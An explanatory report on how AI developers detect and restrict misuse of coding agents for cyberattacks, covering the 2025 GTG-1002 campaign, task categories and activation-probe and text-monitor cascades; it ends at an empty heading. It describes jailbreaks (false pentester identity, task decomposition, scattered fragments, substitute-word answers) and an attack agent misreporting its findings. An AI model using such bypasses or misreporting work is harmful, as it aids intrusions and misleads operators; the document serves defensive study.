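# Developer safeguards against misuse of coding agents, and their cost to security work

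## How coding agents are misused and where a developer can intervene

A coding agent is a language model that writes code and runs tools in a loop, with little human input between steps. Anthropic's Claude Code is a widely used example. To fix a bug, the agent reads the files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until the tests pass. An attacker can use the same loop against a computer network, where the agent runs a scanner, reads the output, picks a likely weakness and tries it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists three developments behind such attacks: models can follow complex instructions and code well, they can act many times in a row without waiting for a person, and they can use software tools, which in an attack may include password crackers and network scanners.

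Much of security work is dual use, meaning useful to both attackers and defenders. An administrator may scan her company's network to find a forgotten server before an intruder does, and the intruder can run the same scan. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a misuse detector built at the company Reflection AI. The paper classifies network scanning as dual use, along with penetration testing, in which the owner of a system hires someone to attack it and report the weak points. It always classifies writing a patch as harmless and stealing credentials or releasing a worm as harmful. Scanning and testing count as harmful only when their purpose is harmful, which often depends on who owns the network, and the wording of a request seldom shows that.

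### What the developer can see

A session is one continuous run of an agent with one user. It contains the user's requests, the model's reasoning and replies, the commands the agent sends to its tools, and the results. The results can matter more than the requests. For example, a user may ask the agent only to "check this server", while the output shows whose server it is.

When the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can in principle inspect all of this, along with the account's payment details and the timing of its requests. The developer can also run a small classifier, called an activation probe, on the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it works. People can read only a tiny fraction of the traffic. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the company's automated checks must handle trillions of tokens, the word fragments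 that models read and write.

Many customers reach a model through a cloud company that resells it. The developer's agreement with that company then determines what the developer can see. The cloud company usually holds the customer's identity and billing records and may also hold the session logs, so the developer can be left running automated checks on the text while knowing little about the user.

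The developer can't see how people use downloaded weights (the files of numbers that make up a model), because the model runs on the user's machine. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Forlini (2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*) that attackers can turn to open models of similar ability, which may be harder to set up but cost less. This limits what any safeguard on a hosted model can achieve, since some of the attackers it stops will continue with open models.

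### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. The company believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's full report (2025), the group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

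People chose the targets. They had also built a framework around Claude Code that kept track of each operation, handed out the next task and gathered the results across many sessions. Most of its tools were ordinary open-source security software. To get past the model's training to refuse harmful work, the group combined two jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. First, the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. (In Anthropic's shorter account, they told the model that it was the employee.) The second jailbreak was decomposition, which means splitting a harmful task into parts that each look legitimate. The framework split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for services or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of the agent, none of which had the wider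 context.

After that the agent needed little help. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the agent spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness, writing and testing code to exploit it and, after approval, getting in. Human review and approval took two to ten minutes. In another, the agent spent two to six hours inside a database, extracting account details and sorting the data by intelligence value, while human review took five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that humans made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. At the peak the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first published "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the figure a day later.

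Anthropic gives few details of how it detected the attack. It first noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and says the attack's sustained nature eventually triggered detection, which suggests that it detected a pattern of activity over time rather than a single request. Over the next ten days, its investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

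By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. Anthropic says the confirmed victims include major technology corporations and government agencies. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written by three Anthropic staff members, describes how the agent collected keys inside a victim's cloud systems, used them to move from one system to the next, and packaged tens of thousands of proprietary records. A person directed the final download. The agent also reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

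Outside specialists disputed the importance of the case more than whether it happened. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get these models to do things nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers were not inventing anything new. The article also questions the value of the automation when so few attacks succeeded, and points out that defenders already know how to detect the tools involved. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as attacking computers' addresses) that other organisations could use to check whether the same group had hit them.

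Murray's objection still holds, because Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90 percent figure from request rates and activity patterns in its own logs, and outsiders cannot check it. Tentler's doubt is less convincing now, because an outsider watched agents do this kind of work in 2026.

### The threat in 2026

That outsider was Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge. Starting around October 2, he found about two dozen installations of Cairn, an open-source agent platform, that hackers were using and had accidentally left exposed to the internet, so he could follow what they did. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026), a Reuters report, describes the most prolific of them, a Chinese speaker whose instructions to the agents were fewer than 100 characters long. In about three weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites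 and succeeded at more than 100 companies, typically after about 23 hours of probing. The campaign appeared to use Claude Code together with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Fagerland estimated its cost at roughly $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in.

About one attempt in twelve worked, but an attempt cost around four dollars, so an attacker can afford the low success rate. It is less clear how deep the intrusions went. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. SharkNinja, one of the victims, said the affected site held only product support information, and the farm equipment maker Deere saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive data.

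Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that the operating model of GTG-1002 has spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated. One Russian-speaking espionage operation had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. A lone French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how common such operations are.

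Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 80 percent had misused Claude Code. They scored each account on the threat it posed, the model's contribution and the likely impact. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. Most of the 832 accounts used the model to prepare attacks, mainly to write malware, and only 54 used it to move between systems inside a victim's network.

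In *The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane*, published in Fortune, Lake (2026) reports that many security specialists call October 2026 "Black October", and gives several causes for the month's incidents. Researchers using AI models had found two decade-old flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, and within days the US cybersecurity agency listed them as under active attack. Some hackers used AI tools directly. In other incidents, AI companies' own agents did things that nobody had authorised, and some incidents were caused by human error.

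The best source on the size of the rise is a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, published in Claims Journal as *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most of the firms reported sharp increases in breaches, many of them between 30 and 100 percent compared with the previous year or the rest of 2026. The Israeli firm Sygnia saw attacks triple and turned victims away. But Sophos and Huntress had flat incident counts, and Rapid7 had 41 percent more incidents but no increase in severe ones. Experts blame freely available agent tools. The survey cannot confirm this because the firms counted different things (calls, cases, critical cases) and the PHP flaws became public in the same month. The figures support little more than the conclusion that break-ins rose and that AI was a large but unmeasured part of the cause.

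### The points of intervention

A developer can intervene at five points, from the model to the people allowed to use it. Anthropic described most of its safeguards in August 2025, a month before it detected GTG-1002, so the campaign shows fairly well what each can and cannot catch.

The developer can first train the model to decline requests for malicious code or for help with an attack. Of the five interventions, only this one remains in place when someone downloads the weights, but whoever holds the weights can train it away. On a hosted model, it works against blunt requests, though GTG-1002 got around it with a false identity and careful wording.

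The next layer is a classifier, an automated system that labels a request, reply or session as allowed or harmful. Anthropic's are versions of Claude that run alongside the conversation. When one flags something, the system can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. Two numbers measure a classifier's performance. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. If 50 sessions in a day are harmful and it flags 45, its recall is 90 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If 10,000 sessions are harmless and it flags 200, the rate is 2 percent, and 200 people have had their work interrupted needlessly. Neither number means much alone, because a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall. Alfano and colleagues therefore give both for their probe, which caught 93.1 percent of the harmful passages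 in test sessions at a setting that flagged no more than 5 percent of a separate set of harmless sessions. Decomposition can get past this layer, because a classifier that checks one small job at a time may flag none of them.

Developers can address this by monitoring whole sessions. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries together for conduct that appears harmful only in aggregate. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, but a count of attack techniques would have missed the group, because it used 30 distinct techniques, a number similar to that of dozens of medium-risk accounts. The group differed in how its agent chained the steps together without human direction, and Anthropic is now developing signals for that pattern. Because the framework spread its work over many sessions, some developers also want monitors that combine evidence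 from many accounts.

A developer can also respond to an account's pattern of use by capping how fast it sends requests, warning its owner or banning it. Several requests per second, sustained for hours, stand out whatever the text says. Misuse is harder to attribute when attackers steal API keys, the secret codes with which a customer's software logs in to the model, because the traffic then appears to come from the customer. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and rotated among them to blend in with their owners' normal use. A ban in such a case also cuts off the victim. Because bans come late, investigators also try to use what they learn from each case. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the team feeds its findings back into classifiers and policies and shares some of them with governments and other partners.

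Finally, developers can check who gets access. GTG-1002 claimed to work for a security firm, and nobody asked for proof. On its most capable models, the Claude Fable and Mythos families, Anthropic now blocks prohibited activity such as ransomware development outright, and lets defenders do riskier dual-use work through a verification scheme. In the period to August 2026, it found no malicious cyber operations on those models, which is encouraging but covers only what Anthropic could detect. Restricting access has also made it worth stealing. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

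## Deciding which security tasks to block, restrict or allow

A classifier cannot apply a rule such as "no cyberattacks", because an attack and a penetration test can consist of the same commands. Developers' rules for people avoid this problem by referring to permission. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, makes approved security users accept a policy against compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of a computer system. The ban includes dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. An investigator with access to contracts and emails could apply that rule after the event, but a classifier has only the session, which seldom includes a contract.

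So developers write a second set of rules that sorts tasks into categories, and the category determines what the classifier does. Writing ransomware goes in one category, for example, and patching a flaw in another. The two sets of rules do not match exactly, so the classifier can block someone who has not broken the first set. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

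### Anthropic's four categories

The most detailed task rules any developer has published are Anthropic's, released in July 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories. Several of the examples involve an exploit, code that uses a flaw to make a system do something its owner did not intend.

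| Category | Examples | Reason for the line | What Fable 5 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, denial-of-service attacks, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software, tampering with logs, sending out stolen data | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Blocks all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, guessing or stealing passwords, gaining higher privileges, finding flaws that other models cannot | Professionals do this daily, but only their identity and authorisation separate it from an attack | Blocks it until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
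| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, gathering public information about a network, finding flaws that other tools already find | Defenders use it more than attackers | Allows many requests but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, patching, log analysis, incident response, reverse-engineering malware | Little or no chance of abuse | Allows it, apart from false positives |

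A task can fall into the prohibited category because it has little direct defensive benefit, is overtly criminal, or contributes to a very high degree of harm. The third criterion covers work that defenders do, and Anthropic acknowledges that this includes hiding from security software and moving data out of a network.

The high-risk dual-use category covers some targets as well as techniques. It includes any security assessment of industrial control systems, the core of a telephone network or the systems that settle payments between banks, presumably because a mistake or a lie about authorisation would do so much damage.

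These classifiers do not cover fraudulent emails that contain no malware, although emails that deliver malware are prohibited. They also do not cover cheating in games, solving captchas or stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded subjects.

Developers disagree about where some tasks belong. Alfano and colleagues, who built the detector at Reflection AI, always count stealing credentials as harmful. Anthropic classifies password attacks as high-risk dual use because penetration testers carry them out with the owner's consent. The same session could therefore count as a correct detection for one company and a false positive for the other, so comparing their published detection rates is risky.

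### Asymmetry and uplift

Two tests account for most of these placements. The first is whether a task helps attackers much more than defenders. Writing ransomware clearly does, and installing a patch clearly does not. Exploits are less certain, because a tester can use one to prove to a sceptical manager that a flaw matters, and an intruder can use the same one to break in.

The other test is uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. If a free scanner does the job equally well, blocking the task inconveniences defenders while barely hindering attackers.

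Both tests apply to the search for software flaws, and blocking that work could hurt defenders considerably. Anthropic relies on the long-held view among security specialists that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly does more good than harm, because defenders learn what to fix. Attackers can also learn from disclosures, by building an exploit from a public report or studying a patch to work out what it repairs. Anthropic responded in July by blocking the automatic writing of exploits and leaving most flaw-finding unrestricted, with an exception for very complex flaws that typically only top experts can identify.

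The reasoning behind the exception is that if many models can find a flaw, attackers will probably find it whatever Anthropic does, so it is better that the owner finds it first. If only Fable can find it, an attacker who used Fable would know of a flaw that most defenders could not find with their own tools. The block also stops honest owners from finding the flaw, which is one reason to offer Mythos to approved organisations.

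Anthropic's own measurements give some support to treating finding flaws differently from exploiting them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an evaluation in which models looked for flaws in open-source programs, without being told where they were, and then tried to exploit them. Mythos 5.1 found something in 78.7 percent of trials, and Claude Opus 5, a less capable model that anyone can use, in 79.4 percent. But Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, and Opus 5 on only 4. On this evidence, the restricted model is no better at finding flaws but considerably better at exploiting them. However, the programs all had inputs already known to crash them, so the result is weak evidence about the rare, difficult flaws that the exception was meant for.

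The exception must also have been hard to apply, because nobody knows before searching a file whether it contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that experts have missed for twenty years. The request to look for bugs is the same in both cases.

Anthropic has since adopted a rule based on a distinction that a classifier can detect, between source code and compiled binaries. Binaries are the machine-readable form in which companies ship most commercial software. Under the rule, which Anthropic introduced for Opus 5 in July 2026 and extended to Fable 5.1 in September, every user may search source code for flaws, but the classifiers still block searches of binaries. Anthropic treats the two differently because people who maintain a program have its source code, while an attacker often has only the binary. Anthropic says its current policy also lets the model write an input that demonstrates a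 flaw, as long as the input stops short of a working exploit.

Access to a program's source code is a rough proxy for good intentions, because attackers can download open-source code and a hospital that buys closed software can check only the binary. Anthropic blocks searches of binaries, though it acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for them.

A dispute in June 2026 put the uplift test under political pressure. Fable 5 came out on June 9. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on it, after learning that Amazon researchers had prompted the model past its safeguards. They had got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including OpenAI's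 GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

By the uplift test, then, the bypass hardly mattered. Anthropic had an interest in that result because its product was off the market, and it reported that the other models could do the work but not how often they succeeded. A developer may still block a task that it believes gives attackers nothing new. By the time the government lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases and, by its own account, flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

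### OpenAI's boundary

OpenAI publishes a shorter list, organised by type of job. Ordinary users can have its models review code for security problems, write patches, work out how someone might attack a system (threat modelling) and do general defensive work. Verified defenders get fewer refusals when they analyse malware, respond to incidents, check whether reported flaws are real or build rules for detecting attacks. OpenAI requires a separate, stricter approval for penetration testing, exploit development and red teaming, in which specialists imitate a real attacker to test how well an organisation detects and responds to attacks.

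OpenAI draws the line between patching and exploiting in much the same place as Anthropic. It released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the public version reviews and patches code but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is usable (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

Anthropic's July policy classifies malware analysis as benign, while OpenAI lists it among the jobs for verified defenders. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Anthropic warned in the October 2026 version of its help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis by unverified users. A researcher relying on the July categories would not have expected these interruptions.

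OpenAI's boundary also depends on the model. In June 2026, OpenAI described it only for GPT-5.5 and a specialised version of that model. By the end of November, a verified defender with the lower level of approval got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but faced the standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. The original Astra was the first model to reach the level that OpenAI calls Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that such a model, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems and without step-by-step direction. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use work for users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

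The same request for an exploit can get different answers depending on the model, whether the user has been approved, and the user's record. OpenAI does not regard writing exploits as wrong in itself. It trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for its most trusted customers. In OpenAI's tests, the model completed 95 percent of requests that involved chaining exploits, bypassing logins and gaining higher privileges, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).

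### Sorting six requests

One security team could make all of the following requests in an ordinary month. The second column shows where each request falls in Anthropic's July categories, and the third shows where it falls in OpenAI's list of jobs.

| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI | What the text cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a known flaw | Benign | Open to all users | Little that matters |
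| Reverse-engineer a malware sample | Benign | Fewer refusals for verified defenders | Whether the user wants to stop the malware or reuse it |
| Scan public hosts | Low-risk dual use | Not listed | Who owns the hosts and what the user will do next |
| Write an exploit for one's own server | High-risk dual use | Stricter approval | Whose server it is and where else the exploit will run |
| Gain higher privileges during a paid test | High-risk dual use | Stricter approval | Whether a contract exists and covers this system |
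| Erase logs | Prohibited if it hides activity | Not listed | What the logs record and why the user wants them gone |

Only the patch request can be safely classified from its wording alone. The malware request almost can, but its category can change within a session. Analyzing a sample to see how it works is benign, but asking the agent to fix the part that crashes is malware development, because Anthropic counts debugging and improving malware as developing it. A classifier therefore has to keep checking the session after it allows the first request.

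Whether scanning, exploiting or gaining privileges on a system is legitimate depends on whether the user has permission. Anthropic still allows many scanning requests, because scanning public systems does little damage by itself and free tools already do it.

The exploit is a harder case, because even proof that the user owns the server would not remove the risk of misuse. The exploit will probably work on other servers that run the same software with the same flaw, and the developer cannot control where it goes. Checking the user's identity and employer addresses that risk better than checking who owns the server, and both companies have chosen to verify the user.

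For the paid test, the developer lacks the contract, which sets what the tester may touch and when. A developer can verify that someone works for a testing firm without knowing whether a particular target is one of the firm's clients. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for customers who build on its models, states that the company's approval governs access to the model and does not set the scope of an engagement. OpenAI leaves enforcing the scope to the customer's own software, and advises customers to check each sensitive command against the approved scope before it runs and to stop if no review is available.

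Anthropic names log tampering among its prohibited tasks, but administrators routinely delete old logs to free disk space, which is benign system administration, and the command can be identical. The rest of the session often helps distinguish the two. An agent that deletes every log older than 90 days is probably tidying up, while one that broke into the server ten minutes earlier and removes only that morning's entries is hiding something, though it could be working for a red team.

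### Where the scheme comes under strain

Red teams are the hardest case for these rules. They are useful because they behave like real intruders, so they need to evade security software, keep a hidden channel to the machines they control and move harmless data out of the network. A company that never sees these techniques in a test doesn't know whether its staff would notice them in an attack. Anthropic's July policy prohibited all three.

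Anthropic's explanations at the time were hard to reconcile. In a help page from the same month, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, it described prohibited activities as having little or no legitimate defensive use, gave mass removal of data as an example, and ruled out exemptions through its ordinary application process. In the policy for Fable 5, however, it acknowledged that defenders regularly hide from security software and move data out. It justified the ban by the potential for harm and by how often these techniques appear in real attacks, and added that the category might change.

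The current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, in place by December 2026, lets organisations that pass a stricter check use Anthropic's models for red teaming, imitating known attackers and developing offensive tools. For all users, it bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The list of bans doesn't mention hiding from security software, log tampering or malware development. It isn't exhaustive, so red teams may still be barred from these activities, but it would be hard to imitate an attacker convincingly without hiding from security software.

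Anthropic has thus accepted most of the objection. "Prohibited" in the July table now seems to mean blocked by default for unverified users, with a smaller core of tasks blocked for everyone. OpenAI's wording is less accommodating. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI tells even trusted users that it aims to prevent data exfiltration, malware creation, and destructive or unauthorised testing. Read literally, that would stop an approved red team from building the imitation malware it needs for a test, even though OpenAI lists red teaming as an approved use.

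The uplift test has a different weakness, because what it allows depends on what other companies release. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding it that month, when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a great deal. The same trick would gain an attacker nothing today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic treats this change as correct because the baseline of what other tools can do has moved, even though the model behaves identically in both cases.

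Looser rules for abilities that are "widely available" among models make sense for a five-year-old flaw that most owners have had time to fix. They are less reassuring when a strong open-weight model comes out, because a flaw that only Fable could find before the release may then count as ordinary, though it is just as dangerous and nobody has patched it. Two companies with equally strong models could also each justify a looser rule by pointing to the other. Anthropic's policy does not define how many models must have an ability, or how reliable they must be, for it to count as "widely available".

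Uplift also varies with the attacker. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a newsletter commentary, argues that Mythos is much more dangerous than the rival model GLM 5.2 in the hands of an amateur, while a state with hundreds of offensive experts would gain far less from using Mythos instead. An expert may get a weak model to find a flaw over fifty attempts, where a beginner would give up or fail to recognise the one good answer. Anthropic accounts for this when it grades jailbreaks by giving a lower score to output whose useful parts only an expert could pick out. A yes-or-no comparison of what other models could find, like the one Anthropic published after the Amazon report, does not account for the attacker's skill.

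OpenAI's boundary is less affected by these shifts, since it depends on the strength of OpenAI's own models and whether the user is approved, and its published lists do not refer to rivals. But it can keep refusing work that attackers easily get done elsewhere. For tasks that weaker models already do well, such as searching source code for common flaws, Anthropic's test seems the better guide, because blocking them would mostly hurt defenders. Exploit writing is different for now, because stronger models are much better at it. In Anthropic's tests on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131. With a gap that wide, an uplift test and a fixed limit on capability lead to the same rule, and both companies block the task for users they have not verified.

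## Detecting misuse within a session

Once a developer has sorted tasks into categories, it needs a detector to classify each session while the agent is still working. Developers use two kinds, activation probes and text monitors. A text monitor is a second language model that reads what the user and the agent write. Text monitors are easier to set up and change, while probes take very little compute to run. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all now use the two together in some form.

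### Reading the text with a second model

The simplest text monitor is an ordinary language model that is given the developer's policy and the conversation in a prompt and asked for a score. Alfano and colleagues set up three such monitors to compare with their probe at Reflection AI. Each monitor received 42 detailed policy questions and the conversation up to a marked passage, and returned the probability, from 0 to 100, that the passage requested or supplied prohibited help. A score above a set threshold raised an alert. In one test session, a user presented the destruction of billing data as routine clean-up. The model Kimi K3 raised no alert because it scored the request at 55 and the agent's actions at 50, below the respective thresholds of 63 and 73.

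A monitor of this kind works with any model because it needs only the text, and the developer can change the policy by editing the prompt. Its main drawback is cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that using a comparably capable model to check every interaction could double the cost of running the service.

Long agent sessions require more computation to monitor, because the monitor has to judge each step in light of everything before it. A typical session in the Reflection AI test set has about 19,000 tokens and about 19 passages to judge. If the monitor rereads the session from the start for each passage, it reads 1,000 tokens for the first, 2,000 for the second and so on, for a total of 190,000, or ten times the length of the session. Reusing saved computation avoids much of this. With the 85 percent reuse that Alfano and colleagues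 assume, the monitor has to process only about 28,500 tokens anew.

A developer can cut the cost by training a smaller model to detect misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's early system, in which one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output as it appeared. The researchers trained both on artificial examples generated from a written description of harmful and permitted content. The system increased computing costs by 23 percent and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic.

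Attackers could evade the input and output classifiers because neither saw the whole exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods. In one, attackers got a harmful question past the input classifier by scattering it in fragments through harmless material, such as a large body of code. In the other, they had the model answer in substitute words, so that the answer looked innocent to the output classifier, which had not seen the question. Such tricks also make the model perform worse. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent in one case and 49 percent in the other.

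To fix this, Anthropic replaced its pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. The company had people try to make both systems answer eight forbidden questions, and counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five. The attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but it is based on only two cases. The exchange classifier also cost about 50 percent more to run.

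### Reading the model's internal states

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of activations, which reflect the token and the text before it. In Beam, the Reflection AI model, the list has 5,120 numbers per layer. The simplest probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀h₅₁₂₀ + b)

The h's are the activations, the w's and b are fixed numbers set during training, and σ converts any total into a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, the developer runs the model over labelled conversations, records the activations and, without changing the model, adjusts the w's and b until harmful text scores high and harmless text scores low.

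Probes require little extra computation because they use activations the model has to compute anyway. In an early Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the size of the main model, while adding almost no computation.

A probe scores every token, and the developer must decide how to combine the scores. Averaging over the whole session works badly when the session is long. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request each score 0.9 and the other 19,950 tokens each score 0.05. The average is 0.052, which is hardly different from the average for a harmless session. Taking the single highest score avoids this dilution, but one odd token can then cause a false alarm. A common compromise is to average the scores over each short run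 of neighbouring tokens and take the highest average.

Kramár and colleagues built probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results, so they changed how the probe combined its scores. Their preferred design scores each window of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important, and uses the highest score. It was about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro used as text monitors, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

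Google has since put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini. However, the study covers only what users send, and an agent can do harm through commands that the user never specified. The techniques also did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted their prompts to the defence.

Probes are less flexible than text monitors. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so the developer needs a new one for each new model. When the policy changes, as Anthropic's rules for red teams did this year, the developer has to relabel examples and retrain the probe. A company that rents a model usually cannot see the model's activations.

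### Chaining a cheap detector and a costly one

In a cascade, a detector that uses little compute checks all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second detector that uses more. The first detector can produce many false positives, since each only leads to a second check. If the traffic contains 10,000 harmless exchanges and 100 harmful ones, and the first detector flags 10 percent of the harmless exchanges and 98 percent of the harmful ones, the second detector has to check 1,098 exchanges instead of 10,100. If the second detector then flags 2 percent of the harmless exchanges it receives and 90 percent of the harmful ones, the cascade flags 20 harmless exchanges and about 88 harmful ones.

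Two of the twelve misses in this example occurred at the first-stage detector, so the second-stage detector never examined them. Developers set the first-stage threshold low to reduce such misses. For Anthropic's cascade, Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold at which the first-stage detector flagged the vast majority of known attacks.

Their first cascade used two text classifiers, the smaller of which needed about a third as much compute as the larger. The small classifier read every exchange and passed about 10 percent of them to the large one. If reading one exchange with the large classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 units per exchange for the small classifier and 0.10 for the large one. The small classifier therefore accounts for 77 percent of the total, so any large further saving had to come from it.

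Anthropic therefore replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. For the second stage, it combined a probe with a text classifier, because the two tended to pick up different signals. The new system used an eighth as much compute as the earlier cascade and less than a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone. Anthropic ran it on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05 percent of that traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attacker found a method that got the protected model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

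Those questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed instructions about these weapons, whereas security professionals routinely make requests that look like attacks. Kramár and colleagues consider cyber misuse a particularly difficult case for this reason, and because harmful prompts somewhat resemble ordinary coding. Anthropic's result is therefore not a reason to expect a flag rate of 0.05 percent from a cyber classifier.

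The Gemini cascade did deal with cyber misuse. It lets a request through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a decision if the score is in between. When about 8 percent of requests went to Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. It also did better than Flash alone at a setting that cost about a fiftieth as much as sending every request to Flash.

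The upper threshold also limits how often the expensive detector can override the probe. When both detectors must flag misuse before the system acts, the cascade can never catch more than the expensive detector would alone. This is a drawback if the probe is the better of the two, as it sometimes is.

By early 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both deployed cascades that begin with a probe, according to the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer cascade for the company's internal traffic. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the text, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI built this system mainly to catch misbehaviour by its own models, but it would also suit detecting misuse by customers. SecurityWeek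 reports that OpenAI's probes check every token the model produces.

In November 2026, OpenAI researchers described how they train such probes. According to a comparison of published probes by Alfano and colleagues, OpenAI's design weights tokens by learned importance, lets the influence of earlier tokens decay, and is trained on one label per turn (a single message or reply). Anthropic's probe is also trained on turns, and Google's is trained on whole conversations. In a coding session, one turn can contain dozens of harmless steps and a single harmful one, and the label does not identify the harmful step.

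### The Iris Cyber Probe

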